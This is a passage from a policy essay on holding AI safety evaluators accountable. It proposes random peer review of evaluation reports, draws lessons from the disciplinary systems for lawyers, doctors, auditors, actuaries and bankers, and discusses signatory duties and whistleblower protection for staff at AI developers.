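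The November review of the section on AI research shows how comparing the private and public versions can reveal wording that is accurate but misleading. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

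Anthropic commissioned these reviews, and nobody has published a comparable review of METR's own work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could request an external review of the August report but had not. A review commissioned by the trust would at least be more independent of the managers whose judgement was in question.

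### A workable review of one report

METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 would be a good first subject for peer review because it is recent and short, and METR has already listed its evidence.

**Selection.** Evaluators register each evaluation when it starts, so that nobody can hide one that went badly. A body independent of both evaluators and developers, perhaps a government AI institute, then picks a quarter of them at random for inspection. An evaluator that does six evaluations a year has an 82% chance of having at least one picked.

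From the day of registration, the evaluator keeps its test code, transcripts, notes on abandoned attempts and every draft of the report. For two years, the developer keeps a working copy of the exact model tested. It must run the model when a reviewer asks, but need not offer it to customers.

The independent body appoints three reviewers. One works for another evaluator that is not competing for the same contract, one is a statistician, and one knows the danger being tested. For Mythos 5.1, the third might be a machine learning researcher at a university. METR could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest but could not nominate a friend.

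The reviewers spend two weeks on the file, on the developer's premises if necessary. They rerun 10 of the 212 benchmarks, chosen at random. If a fifth of Anthropic's scores were badly wrong, 10 reruns would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one. The reviewers also read a random sample of transcripts, run an automated search over the rest, and compare METR's first draft with the text that Anthropic edited. Each reviewer writes down a judgement before hearing the others'.

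The reviewers publish a few pages that grade the test design, the elicitation, the handling of transcripts and the inference separately. A single overall grade would hide what is likely to be the most common problem, sound testing followed by an overconfident conclusion. The reviewers also describe what they could not see and where they disagreed, and METR may add a reply. Anthropic may remove technical secrets but not a grade or a dissent. If the reviewers find a serious fault, METR corrects its report, and a disciplinary body takes over only if there are signs of misconduct.

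A review by three people over two weeks takes six person-weeks. Twenty reviews a year would take 120 person-weeks, or two to three full-time staff plus some administration, which a government institute or a modest levy on developers could fund. Recruiting reviewers would be harder than funding them. The independent body could begin with four or five reviews of evaluations whose authors volunteer. Volunteers will probably be the more careful evaluators, so their grades would be weak evidence about the field as a whole, but these first reviews would show how often three competent reviewers agree about the same file. If reviewers seldom agree, the grades are not yet reliable enough to use against anyone.

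## Complaints and sanctions

Peer review can correct a careless evaluation, but a reviewer who finds invented results needs a body to report them to. Lawyers, doctors and the auditors of listed companies answer to bodies that can investigate them and bar them from practice. In California, the state bar disciplines lawyers and the medical board disciplines doctors. The PCAOB inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies.

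### From complaint to penalty

Anyone may complain to the State Bar of California about a lawyer, free of charge. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes what happens next:

1. The bar's prosecutors read the complaint and decide, usually within 60 days, whether to investigate. If they close it, the person who complained can ask a separate unit to look again.
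2. Investigators interview witnesses and can subpoena bank records. They look for "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the "more likely than not" of most lawsuits and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.
3. The prosecutors tell the lawyer what charges they plan to bring, and either side can ask for a confidential settlement meeting. If they do not settle, the prosecutors file public charges.
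4. A judge of the State Bar Court hears the case. Either side can appeal to a panel of three judges, who consider it afresh.
5. The court can issue a reprimand itself, but only the California Supreme Court can suspend or disbar a lawyer.

The Medical Board of California also accepts complaints from anyone. Its staff screen them, with help from a medical consultant when the complaint is about the quality of care, and investigators look into the serious ones. The state attorney general's office then files any charges. An administrative judge hears the case, and a panel of doctors and lay members of the board decides it. The accused doctor can challenge the decision in court.

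The PCAOB takes tips from the public and can also start a case from its own inspections. A firm that loses before a hearing officer can appeal to the board, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| | State Bar of California | Medical Board of California | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing | Clear and convincing | More likely than not |
| When the case becomes public | When prosecutors file charges | When prosecutors file charges | When the case is over |
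| Period | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | 2025 |
| Volume | 21,205 cases opened | 12,047 complaints | 37 completed actions |
| Heaviest penalties | 69 disbarments, 58 suspensions | 40 licences revoked, 90 surrendered | About one in five penalised audit firms lost its registration, most of them temporarily |

The medical figures come from the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) and the audit figures from Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

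Serious penalties are rare. The State Bar of California disciplined 154 lawyers in the year to June 2025, down from 229 the year before. That is about one in 1,800 of the 278,430 lawyers counted in its *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*. The low rate does not prove the bar is lenient, since many complaints have no merit or concern something it cannot punish. The Medical Board of California (2025) closed 7,584 complaints at the first stage in the year to June 2025. It found insufficient evidence in 1,601 of them, had no jurisdiction over 1,586 and found no violation in 1,489. In another 1,439, the person who complained stopped responding.

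Discipline is also slow. Medical cases that went through the attorney general's office took an average of 1,131 days, or just over three years. The bar took an average of 757 days to bring a case to its court, up from 517 in 2020. One lawyer, Drexel Bradshaw, faced charges in 2016 over his handling of an elderly client's money. A trial judge recommended disbarment, an appeal panel cleared him, and the same court later recommended a six-month suspension. The Supreme Court disbarred him in July 2025. Judges will probably disagree more about a test of an AI model than they did about Bradshaw's case, which involved payments to a building company.

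Enforcement also depends on who runs the regulator. The PCAOB completed 28 of its 33 audit cases in 2025 before its chair left in July. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January with Hong Kong audit firm*, reported that the board posted no new disciplinary order between 13 January and 21 July 2026. In November, O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, reported the largest mass revocation in the board's history. The revocations may be mostly administrative, because a rule the PCAOB adopted would let it drop firms that neither file reports nor pay fees for two years.

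The PCAOB has also made its published orders less informative. Its staff now generally name the audited company only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has already disclosed relevant problems, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Enforcement Staff Revises Statement on Recommending the Naming of Issuers* (2026). The board also stopped routinely asking auditors who settle to promise not to deny the findings publicly (PCAOB, 2026). California's Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected a proposal to erase lawyers' disciplinary records automatically, according to JD Supra's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Expungement of Attorney Disciplinary Records*.

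### When a penalty deters

Suppose an evaluator could please a client by softening a report. Let *G* be the evaluator's gain from doing so, *d* the chance that someone detects the fault, *c* the chance that detection leads to a penalty, and *L* the evaluator's loss if it does. Discipline deters a purely self-interested evaluator only if

*d* × *c* × *L* ≥ *G*

In an example with invented numbers, softening the report is worth $400,000 to the evaluator in future contracts, and a penalty would cost the evaluator $3 million. If *d* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.5, the expected loss is $300,000, which is less than the gain, so the threat of a penalty doesn't deter the evaluator. Better checks that raise *d* to 0.4 would double the expected loss to $600,000, which is enough to deter softening.

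The formula leaves out conscience and the damage to an evaluator's reputation when colleagues suspect something they cannot prove. Both make softening a report less tempting than the formula implies. The formula also treats doubling the penalty as equal to doubling the chance of detection, but detection probably matters more. Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does.

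Honest error is a more serious omission. A disciplinary body will sometimes punish an honest evaluator whose report turns out to be wrong. If the chance of this is *e*, honesty carries a risk too, and the condition becomes

(*d* × *c* − *e*) × *L* ≥ *G*

If *d* stays at 0.4 and *e* is 0.1, the left side falls from $600,000 to $300,000, and discipline fails again. Punishing honest mistakes is unfair and also makes dishonesty more attractive, because an evaluator who may be punished either way has less reason to turn down the client's money.

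### An experiment on liability

Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested several ways of keeping sellers honest in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). They had 936 participants play customers and sellers. Each customer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment fixed minor problems, while an expensive one fixed both kinds. The researchers switched four conditions on and off:

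- **Liability:** sellers could not give a treatment too weak to fix the problem.
- **Verifiability:** sellers could not charge for a treatment they had not given.
- **Reputation:** customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- **Competition:** customers could compare several sellers' prices and choose among them.

Without liability, verifiability, reputation or competition, sellers gave the cheap treatment to about half of the customers who needed the expensive one. Liability made the market far more efficient, meaning buyers and sellers together got much more of the possible benefit from trading. In theory, verifiability should have worked as well, but it had at best a minor effect, and reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient without liability.

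The experiment's result on reputation is discouraging for AI evaluation. Reputation did not protect customers even though they learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, and people who rely on an AI evaluation may never learn whether it was right. However, the participants played for small sums over a short session, so they had far less reputation to lose than a real evaluator.

To test liability, the researchers made it impossible for sellers to give too weak a treatment, rather than punishing those who did. In the formula, this is like catching every offence and imposing a ruinous penalty. The result therefore shows only how much perfect enforcement could achieve, and the state bar's figures suggest that real enforcement is far from perfect.

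### Whether colleagues report one another

Clients start many disciplinary cases, but developers will seldom complain about a lenient report, so a disciplinary body for AI evaluators would depend largely on complaints from their colleagues.

Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed American doctors in 2009 about reporting impaired or incompetent colleagues, and published the results in 2010. Of the 1,891 who replied, 64% agreed that doctors should report such colleagues. In the previous three years, 17% had personally known of one where they worked, and two-thirds of those doctors had reported the person. The most common reasons for not reporting were a belief that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%), a belief that nothing would happen as a result (15%) and fear of retribution (12%).

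Two-thirds is a respectable reporting rate, but the doctors were describing their own conduct, so the true rate may be lower. When three colleagues know of a problem, each may also assume that another has already reported it. The chance that at least one reports it may therefore be lower than the roughly 96% expected if each independently had a two-thirds chance of doing so.

Most American states require lawyers to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, and *In re Himmel* (1988) showed that a court would enforce the duty. James Himmel's client had a previous lawyer who kept about $23,000 of her settlement. Himmel negotiated a deal in which that lawyer would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal, civil or disciplinary action. The Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel for a year for failing to report the theft, although his client had told him not to. Illinois lawyers then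 began reporting other lawyers much more often, and they have since filed hundreds of reports a year.

The timing suggests that punishing lawyers who fail to report misconduct works better than just requiring them to report it. But more reports do not always mean that more misconduct is detected, since some lawyers will have reported trivial matters to protect themselves.

A duty to report misconduct would need support in evaluators' contracts. The lawyers' rule exempts information that a lawyer must keep confidential, and nearly everything an evaluator learns at a developer is confidential. If AI evaluators copied the exemption, the duty would cover almost nothing. Their contracts with developers should let them report suspected misconduct to a disciplinary body that is bound to secrecy.

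The California bar also gets reports from banks, which must tell it when a lawyer tries to pay out more from a client trust account than the account holds. These reports do not depend on anyone's courage, and the bar received 738 of them in the year to June 2025. AI evaluation could have similar reports. The systems that run tests can log every attempt, and software could alert the disciplinary body when a published report includes fewer runs than were logged. The evaluator may have a good explanation, such as a broken tool, but would have to give it.

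### Thomas Girardi and the State Bar of California

Thomas Girardi, a Los Angeles trial lawyer famous for the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*, stole from his clients. The State Bar of California received 205 complaints about him over about four decades, many alleging that he had mishandled clients' money, but his public record was clean for most of that time.

In December 2020 a federal judge in Chicago found that Girardi had failed to pass on millions of dollars in settlement money to families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. The bar filed charges only after this finding, in 2021, and the California Supreme Court disbarred him in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

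An outside investigation commissioned by the bar concluded in 2023 that Girardi had cultivated relationships with people at the bar, some of whom received gifts or other benefits, and that his connections had affected how it handled some complaints. When a complaint concerns someone with close ties to the bar, its rules require its prosecutors to step aside for an outside administrator, but this cannot work if staff hide their ties. The requirement applied to 243 complaints in the year to June 2025.

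His case also shows the danger of judging complaints one at a time. A single complaint about a late payment may be a misunderstanding, but dozens about the same lawyer are reason for a full check of his accounts. Clients could not see the pattern because the bar kept closed complaints confidential.

After the scandal, California began requiring lawyers in August 2023 to report credible evidence that another lawyer has stolen client funds or committed certain other serious misconduct. According to the State Bar of California's *2025 PTL Annual Report*, the bar also set up an office to help the public with complaints and appeals, in response to the state auditor's finding that the complaint system needed independent oversight.

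AI evaluators should expect a version of this problem, because their field is so small that a complaint about a famous evaluator would probably go to one of that evaluator's friends.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a small Colorado accounting firm with hundreds of listed clients, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of "massive fraud", saying its staff had copied audit papers from earlier years, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The faulty work affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC permanently barred both from practising before it as accountants.

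The SEC acted within a year of the last filings covered by its case, while Girardi's clients waited decades. The SEC could move faster partly because auditors must keep their files and regulators have a right to see them, and because a copied page with a new date is hard to explain as a difference of professional opinion.

Detection was still late. PCAOB inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but the firm kept its clients until the SEC intervened. A client that wants a cheap signed audit opinion may not mind that its auditor has a bad inspection report.

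The ban also hurt the firm's clients, which needed new auditors, and some had to have old accounts audited again. Other accounting firms could take on the work, although regulators have worried about losing another large firm since Arthur Andersen collapsed. There are so few AI evaluators that a disciplinary body might hesitate to ban even a dishonest group, which would lower *c*. The body could avoid this by banning the people responsible and letting the organisation continue under supervision.

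### What an AI evaluator could lose

Most AI evaluators need no licence, so a disciplinary body has little to take away. Removal from California's registry will stop an auditor only from doing covered audits, and ForHumanity can withdraw only its own credential. If a penalty therefore cost an evaluator $500,000 instead of $3 million, the expected penalty would outweigh a $400,000 gain from misconduct only if the combined chance of detection and punishment exceeded 80%, which no profession achieves.

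Other institutions could raise the cost without a licensing law:

- Governments and insurers could refuse to rely on reports signed by anyone under suspension.
- Donors could make grants conditional on accepting the disciplinary body's decisions, which would matter to groups such as METR and Transluce that depend on donations.
- Commercial evaluators could leave part of each fee with an independent body for two years and forfeit it if they break the rules.
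- The disciplinary body could publish its findings with the names of the people responsible, so that they could not simply move to another firm.

Publication is the easiest of these sanctions to impose and could start first. Losing access to developers' models would be the heaviest penalty, but developers should not be the ones to impose it, since they could use it against any evaluator they disliked.

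Brundage and colleagues want their proposed "auditor of auditors" to be able to fine firms, revoke their credentials and refer serious cases to the authorities. They recommend that people from outside both AI development and auditing have significant representation on its board, and that several governments share the power to appoint and remove board members. These arrangements would make it harder for one industry or country to control the body. Passing a law to give it these powers could take years, and until then they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

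Existing regulators do not fill the gap. The PCAOB's authority covers auditors of listed companies and brokers, so it does not extend to an evaluator that tests AI models but does not audit accounts. This is true even though the board created an enforcement unit called "super intelligence" in November (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

A new body should keep its judges separate from its investigators. It should also use expert reviewers the way California's medical board does. The board recruits practising doctors to advise on whether care was acceptable, but they do not decide the case. AI evaluators could likewise explain what a competent colleague would have done to a panel of people with no stake in the field, who would then decide whether to punish anyone.

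### Misconduct and honest mistakes

Even a good evaluator will sometimes clear a dangerous model. An evaluator whose tests catch 90% of dangerous models has about an 88% chance of missing at least one if 20 dangerous models are tested. A body that punished every miss would eventually punish almost every evaluator, starting with those who tested the largest number of dangerous models.

Older professions base sanctions on how the practitioner behaved. California doctors can lose their licences for gross negligence, repeated negligence, incompetence or dishonesty, but not for a single act of ordinary negligence. Similarly, the PCAOB can suspend or permanently bar an auditor only for intentional or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence. The same principles might be applied to AI evaluators.

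| What the evaluator did | Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results or copied them from an earlier test | Transcripts that are missing or identical to old ones | Permanent ban |
| Changed a conclusion to please the client | Drafts and messages, with no new evidence between versions | Suspension and a published finding |
| Left out runs that weakened the conclusion | Computer logs | Suspension if deliberate, correction if careless |
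| Released a report that no second person had checked | No record of a review | Reprimand, with a heavier penalty if repeated |
| Missed a danger after a careful, fully reported test | A complete file that supports the conclusion | No penalty, but a published account of what went wrong |

The Hong Kong case that Ho reported shows that a regulator can prove a lot without second-guessing professional judgement. The PCAOB found that the audit firm Zhen Hui had completed six audits without the required second reviewer. For one client, the firm's papers did not record who had done the work or when anyone had checked it. For another, the firm had redone the arithmetic in the client's valuation of its own assets without testing the assumptions behind it. The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration, barred its managing partner and fined them $60,000 in total, though both can apply to return after two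 years.

An evaluator could make the mistake of recalculating a developer's risk estimate without asking where the inputs came from. A disciplinary panel could establish that from the file without deciding how dangerous the model was.

Changes made at a client's request will be harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct errors and respond to draft findings, with a record kept of the companies' objections and how the auditor handled them. Unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration, on terms that did not delay the audit. The record would also protect an honest evaluator by showing that a revision was made because of a good argument rather than a threat.

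### Punishing unwelcome findings

A body with the power to punish lenient evaluators can also use it against strict ones. Andreas Georgiou took charge of Greece's statistics office in 2010 and revised the country's 2009 budget deficit upwards to more than 15% of national income. The European Union's statistics agency repeatedly backed his figures. Greek prosecutors still pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had sent figures to the agency without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

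The Georgiou case is a warning against relying too heavily on procedural rules. Procedural breaches are easier to prove than bad judgement, which also makes them a convenient pretext for punishing someone who published an embarrassing number. A developer with a large legal department could look for every form an evaluator missed while preparing a critical report and file a complaint about each one. A small evaluator might drop its next critical report to avoid the cost of defending itself, even if it expected to win.

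Some precautions would make it harder for companies to use complaints against evaluators who criticize their models. A complaint should never delay publication of a report, and the professional body should quickly dismiss complaints about errors that did not affect the conclusion. It should also publish how many complaints come from the companies under evaluation. For cases that go ahead, the disciplinary panel could first read the file with the evaluator's conclusion removed and decide whether the work was adequate. If the panel found fault only after learning that the evaluator had called the model dangerous, it would have good reason to doubt its own decision.

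Evaluators who face penalties only for missing dangers will learn to call every model risky, so an evaluator who deliberately exaggerates a danger should face the same penalty as one who deliberately hides it.

### Legal protection for good-faith work

Evaluators also face legal risks from outside their profession. Someone who tests a model without the developer's agreement may break the terms of service, and may lose their account or be sued. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop wanted "safe harbours", meaning legal and technical protection for evaluators who follow certain rules. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover software security tests but need to extend explicitly to tests for problems such as discrimination or harmful output. Deb Raji, who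 has audited AI systems, said that auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

Security research provides a model for protecting evaluators. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law against people who test security in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise voluntarily not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Developers can make such promises quickly, but they can also easily withdraw them, and the promises do not bind prosecutors.

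It is unclear how much research the legal risk has prevented. Geiger told the workshop that real examples would help the case for protection, which suggests advocates did not have enough of them. When researchers abandon a study after talking to a lawyer, they rarely leave a public record, so a shortage of examples is weak evidence that the problem is small.

Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established best practice. For AI evaluators, the conditions could include keeping full records, disclosing conflicts of interest, collecting no more private data than the test needs, and giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing the details. An evaluator who invented results would lose the protection. Conditional protection would give evaluators a reason to accept a professional code even where no law requires a licence, and a disciplinary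 body could withdraw the protection as a sanction.

Protecting evaluators from lawsuits by developers is easier to justify than protecting them from lawsuits by people harmed by a bad report. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "liability gap", which could leave victims with nobody to sue if the law excused the evaluator and the developer then escaped blame by pointing to the evaluator's report. Accounting law offers a compromise. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that auditors were generally not liable for ordinary negligence to lenders who had no contract with them, but could be liable for fraud. Other states have since drawn the line in different places. A similar rule could protect AI evaluators who make honest mistakes but not those who lie, provided that a clean report never reduced the developer's liability.

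## Evaluators and analysts who work inside AI developers

Employees of AI developers do much of the judging of whether their employers' models are dangerous. Anthropic's own staff wrote the August *Risk Report*, for example, and METR only reviewed it. The employer sets these people's pay, promotion and shares, decides which models and data they can see, and can stop them from publishing. The public still has to rely on them because few outsiders see as much. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, so for a while employees may be the only people able to notice a danger.

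A code of conduct does little for these employees if their employer enforces it. Suppose an evaluator softens a report so that a launch can go ahead. The manager who ought to punish this is probably the one who wanted the softer report, so even if the change is detected, the chance of a penalty is close to zero. If the evaluator refuses to soften the report, the company can punish the refusal and nobody else has a say.

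An outside enforcer gives employees a better argument for refusing a manager. The manager cannot easily argue with "I would lose my licence", and the next person in the job would have to give the same answer. But the enforcer has to protect employees who refuse as well as punish those who give in. Lawyers, actuaries, engineers and Dutch bank staff have tried different versions of this arrangement.

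### Lawyers on the company's payroll

Under the ABA's Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company, not its managers. If the lawyer knows that someone at the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause it substantial injury, the lawyer must normally take the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation that is reasonably certain to cause such injury, the lawyer may reveal enough confidential information to prevent the injury. A lawyer who is fired for taking these steps must make sure the board knows about the firing.

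Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act told the SEC to write a similar rule for lawyers who practise before it, including those whom listed companies employ. It has applied since 2003:

1. The lawyer reports evidence of a material violation to the company's chief legal officer.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it and, unless there was no violation, takes reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately.
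3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer goes to the audit committee or other independent directors.
4. The lawyer may also tell the SEC in some cases, such as to prevent serious financial harm to investors, but does not have to.

Both rules apply only to breaches of law and mainly protect the company and its investors. Neither would clearly apply to an AI model that is legal to build but might help someone make a pathogen.

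Warnings are also lost as they pass up through management. If each of three levels passes on 70% of warnings, only about a third reach the board. An investigation commissioned by General Motors found that company lawyers knew of fatal crashes linked to a faulty ignition switch but did not tell the general counsel about the danger until 2014. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The SEC has almost never punished a lawyer for failing to report up the ladder, so the rule probably adds little pressure to report beyond a lawyer's own conscience.

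The law does not always protect a lawyer who speaks up. Roger Balla was the top lawyer at Gambro, an American distributor of kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of defective dialysis filters. Gambro fired him, and he reported the filters to federal regulators, who seized them. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could not sue for retaliation. It reasoned that his professional rules already required him to report a danger to life, so he did not need a right to sue for the public to be protected.

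That reasoning places a heavy burden on employees, and other courts have protected them more. Bio-Rad, a California company, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, after he reported suspected bribery in China to its audit committee. A jury awarded him about $11 million in 2017, and about $8 million survived on appeal. Developers based in California would be subject to this more protective law, but few of their safety staff are lawyers.

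### Actuaries and the regulator

Actuaries estimate whether insurers and pension schemes have enough money to pay what they owe. In Britain, a pension scheme's actuary must tell the Pensions Regulator about any breach of the law that is likely to matter to the regulator. This duty, now in section 70 of the Pensions Act 2004, overrides the actuary's duty of confidentiality. It grew out of reforms made after the discovery in 1991 that the publisher Robert Maxwell had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

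American property insurers must appoint a named actuary, often an employee, to sign a yearly opinion on whether the insurer has set aside enough for claims. If the actuary later finds that the opinion was wrong because of incorrect data, the actuary has five business days to tell the board. The insurer then has five business days to tell the state regulator and show the actuary that it has done so. If it doesn't, the actuary must tell the regulator directly. An insurer that replaces its actuary must also notify the regulator and describe any significant disagreements with the departing actuary over the previous two years.

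This is a better model for AI than the lawyers' rules because the regulator knows in advance who will sign, and an insurer cannot quietly replace a difficult actuary with an agreeable one.

An actuary's duty to tell the regulator about management's mistakes still does little good if the actuary also runs the company. Roy Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary of Equitable Life, a British insurer, for much of the 1990s. The company had promised some customers generous pensions without setting aside enough to pay for them, and it closed to new business in 2000. Lord Penrose's official inquiry criticised the combination of the two jobs, which regulators had known about and allowed to continue.

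### Engineers and the industrial exemption

A licensed American engineer takes personal responsibility for a design by stamping it. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. But most engineers at manufacturers have no stamp to withhold or licence to lose, because they are exempt from licensing.

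In September 2018, gas explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts killed one person and injured more than 20. The gas company's plans for replacing some old pipes had left out the sensors that controlled the pressure. No licensed engineer had stamped the plans, because Massachusetts exempted utilities from that requirement. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption, and within months the state required a licensed engineer to approve gas work. A licensed engineer might also have missed the omission, but would have had a personal reason to check for it.

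A right to refuse to sign is also of little use if the company can get the signature from someone else. This happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. The company's managers overruled them. NASA wanted a signed recommendation to launch, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to give one. His superior signed instead, and seven astronauts died the next morning.

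### The Dutch bankers' oath

In April 2015, the Netherlands made almost all bank staff, from cashiers to chief executives, subject to a code and an outside tribunal. They swear or affirm that they will act with integrity, weigh everyone's interests carefully and put the customer's interests at the centre. Anyone can report a banker to the foundation that enforces the code. The foundation investigates and can bring the case to a disciplinary committee, which can issue a reprimand, a fine of up to €25,000 or a ban of up to three years from the sector.

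Utz Weitzel and Michael Kirchler ran a field test for *The Banker's Oath and Financial Advice* (2023). Bank employees they reminded of the oath were less likely to put the bank's interests first. This is encouraging, but the test measured only the effect of a reminder. All Dutch bankers had taken the oath and answered to the tribunal, so the test could not show whether the tribunal itself improved behaviour.

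An earlier experiment gives a reason to remind people of the oath rather than the job. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) had 128 employees of a large international bank toss coins in private for money. Employees who had just answered questions about their work reported winning 58% of their tosses, compared with 52% for those asked about other things. Later tests at banks in other regions did not show the same effect, so it may depend on the employer's culture.

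The tribunal's cases have mostly involved fairly junior staff who forged signatures or looked at customers' accounts without a good reason. Banks make many of the reports, and they have little reason to report an employee who misleads the public for the bank's benefit. An AI tribunal that relied on developers for complaints would probably discipline people for leaks but seldom for understating a risk.

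### Who could sign a safety report

AI developers already have some senior safety posts. Anthropic's safety policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the policy is carried out, and in 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder knows the company well and is hard to bully, but also has a large financial stake in it, which is uncomfortably close to Ranson's position at Equitable Life. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises its leaders on risk. A committee would make a poor signatory because no member is personally responsible for its view.

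The head of the team that tested the model would be a better signatory. This person knows which runs the report left out, and can be senior enough to get answers without having the final say on the launch. Few honest people could sign a statement that a frontier model is safe, so the signatory should attest only that the report includes every result that would materially change its conclusion, and that nobody altered the conclusion for reasons other than evidence.

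If the signatory refuses, the actuaries' procedure would work with few changes:

1. The signatory sends written reasons to a body that the chief executive does not control. At OpenAI this could be the board's Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
2. That body has five business days to resolve the matter or tell the government.
3. If the signatory does not receive proof that it has done either, the signatory tells the government directly.
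4. Nobody else may sign in the meantime. If the company replaces the signatory, it must report the change and any disagreements from the previous two years.

In California, the obvious recipient is the attorney general, who enforces the state's AI transparency act and can already take reports from developers' employees. The attorney general would need technical help, perhaps from a government AI institute.

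Developers might respond by appointing a timid signatory, or by blaming the signatory for executives' bad decisions. To reduce the risk of scapegoating, chief executives should also sign a statement, as they already must for a listed company's accounts. Timidity is harder to prevent, and it is the main reason signatories need an outside tribunal that can discipline them and that they can appeal to.

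No such tribunal exists for AI. Developers could set one up by contract, but if they agreed not to hire anyone it had banned, they might break antitrust law. The tribunal could start by hearing cases and publishing its findings, and impose bans only once a statute allowed them.

### Protection for employees who speak up

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he quit in 2024, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them.

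OpenAI and Anthropic also have internal reporting policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy provides a way to report breaches anonymously. These policies make it easier to make a complaint, but each company still investigates itself.

Since January 2026, California's transparency act, SB 53, has barred frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their directors every quarter.

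Sayidali and colleagues criticise the act for protecting only warnings about catastrophes, meaning harm that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. The criticism holds for disclosures about danger, but an employee who reports a breach of the act need not meet that threshold. Since the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, it should protect an evaluator who tells the attorney general that a published safety report is misleading.

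| Who speaks up | About what | To whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk | Attorney general | Yes |
| Safety researcher | A lawful product that could injure 20 people | Attorney general | Probably not |
| Safety researcher | A catastrophic risk | An outside evaluator or a journalist | No |
| Economist | A suppressed study of job losses | Attorney general | Probably not |
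| Embedded evaluator | A catastrophic risk | Attorney general | No, because the developer does not employ them |

Other laws might help in some of these cases. The act's fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for companies of this size. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called them relatively weak (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

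Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that contained nearly the same rules and also covered contractors. Neither proposal was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The amendment might still miss some embedded evaluators, such as those who work at a developer without payment. Congress could also reduce protection. One bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that override included SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees would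 depend on whatever replaced them.

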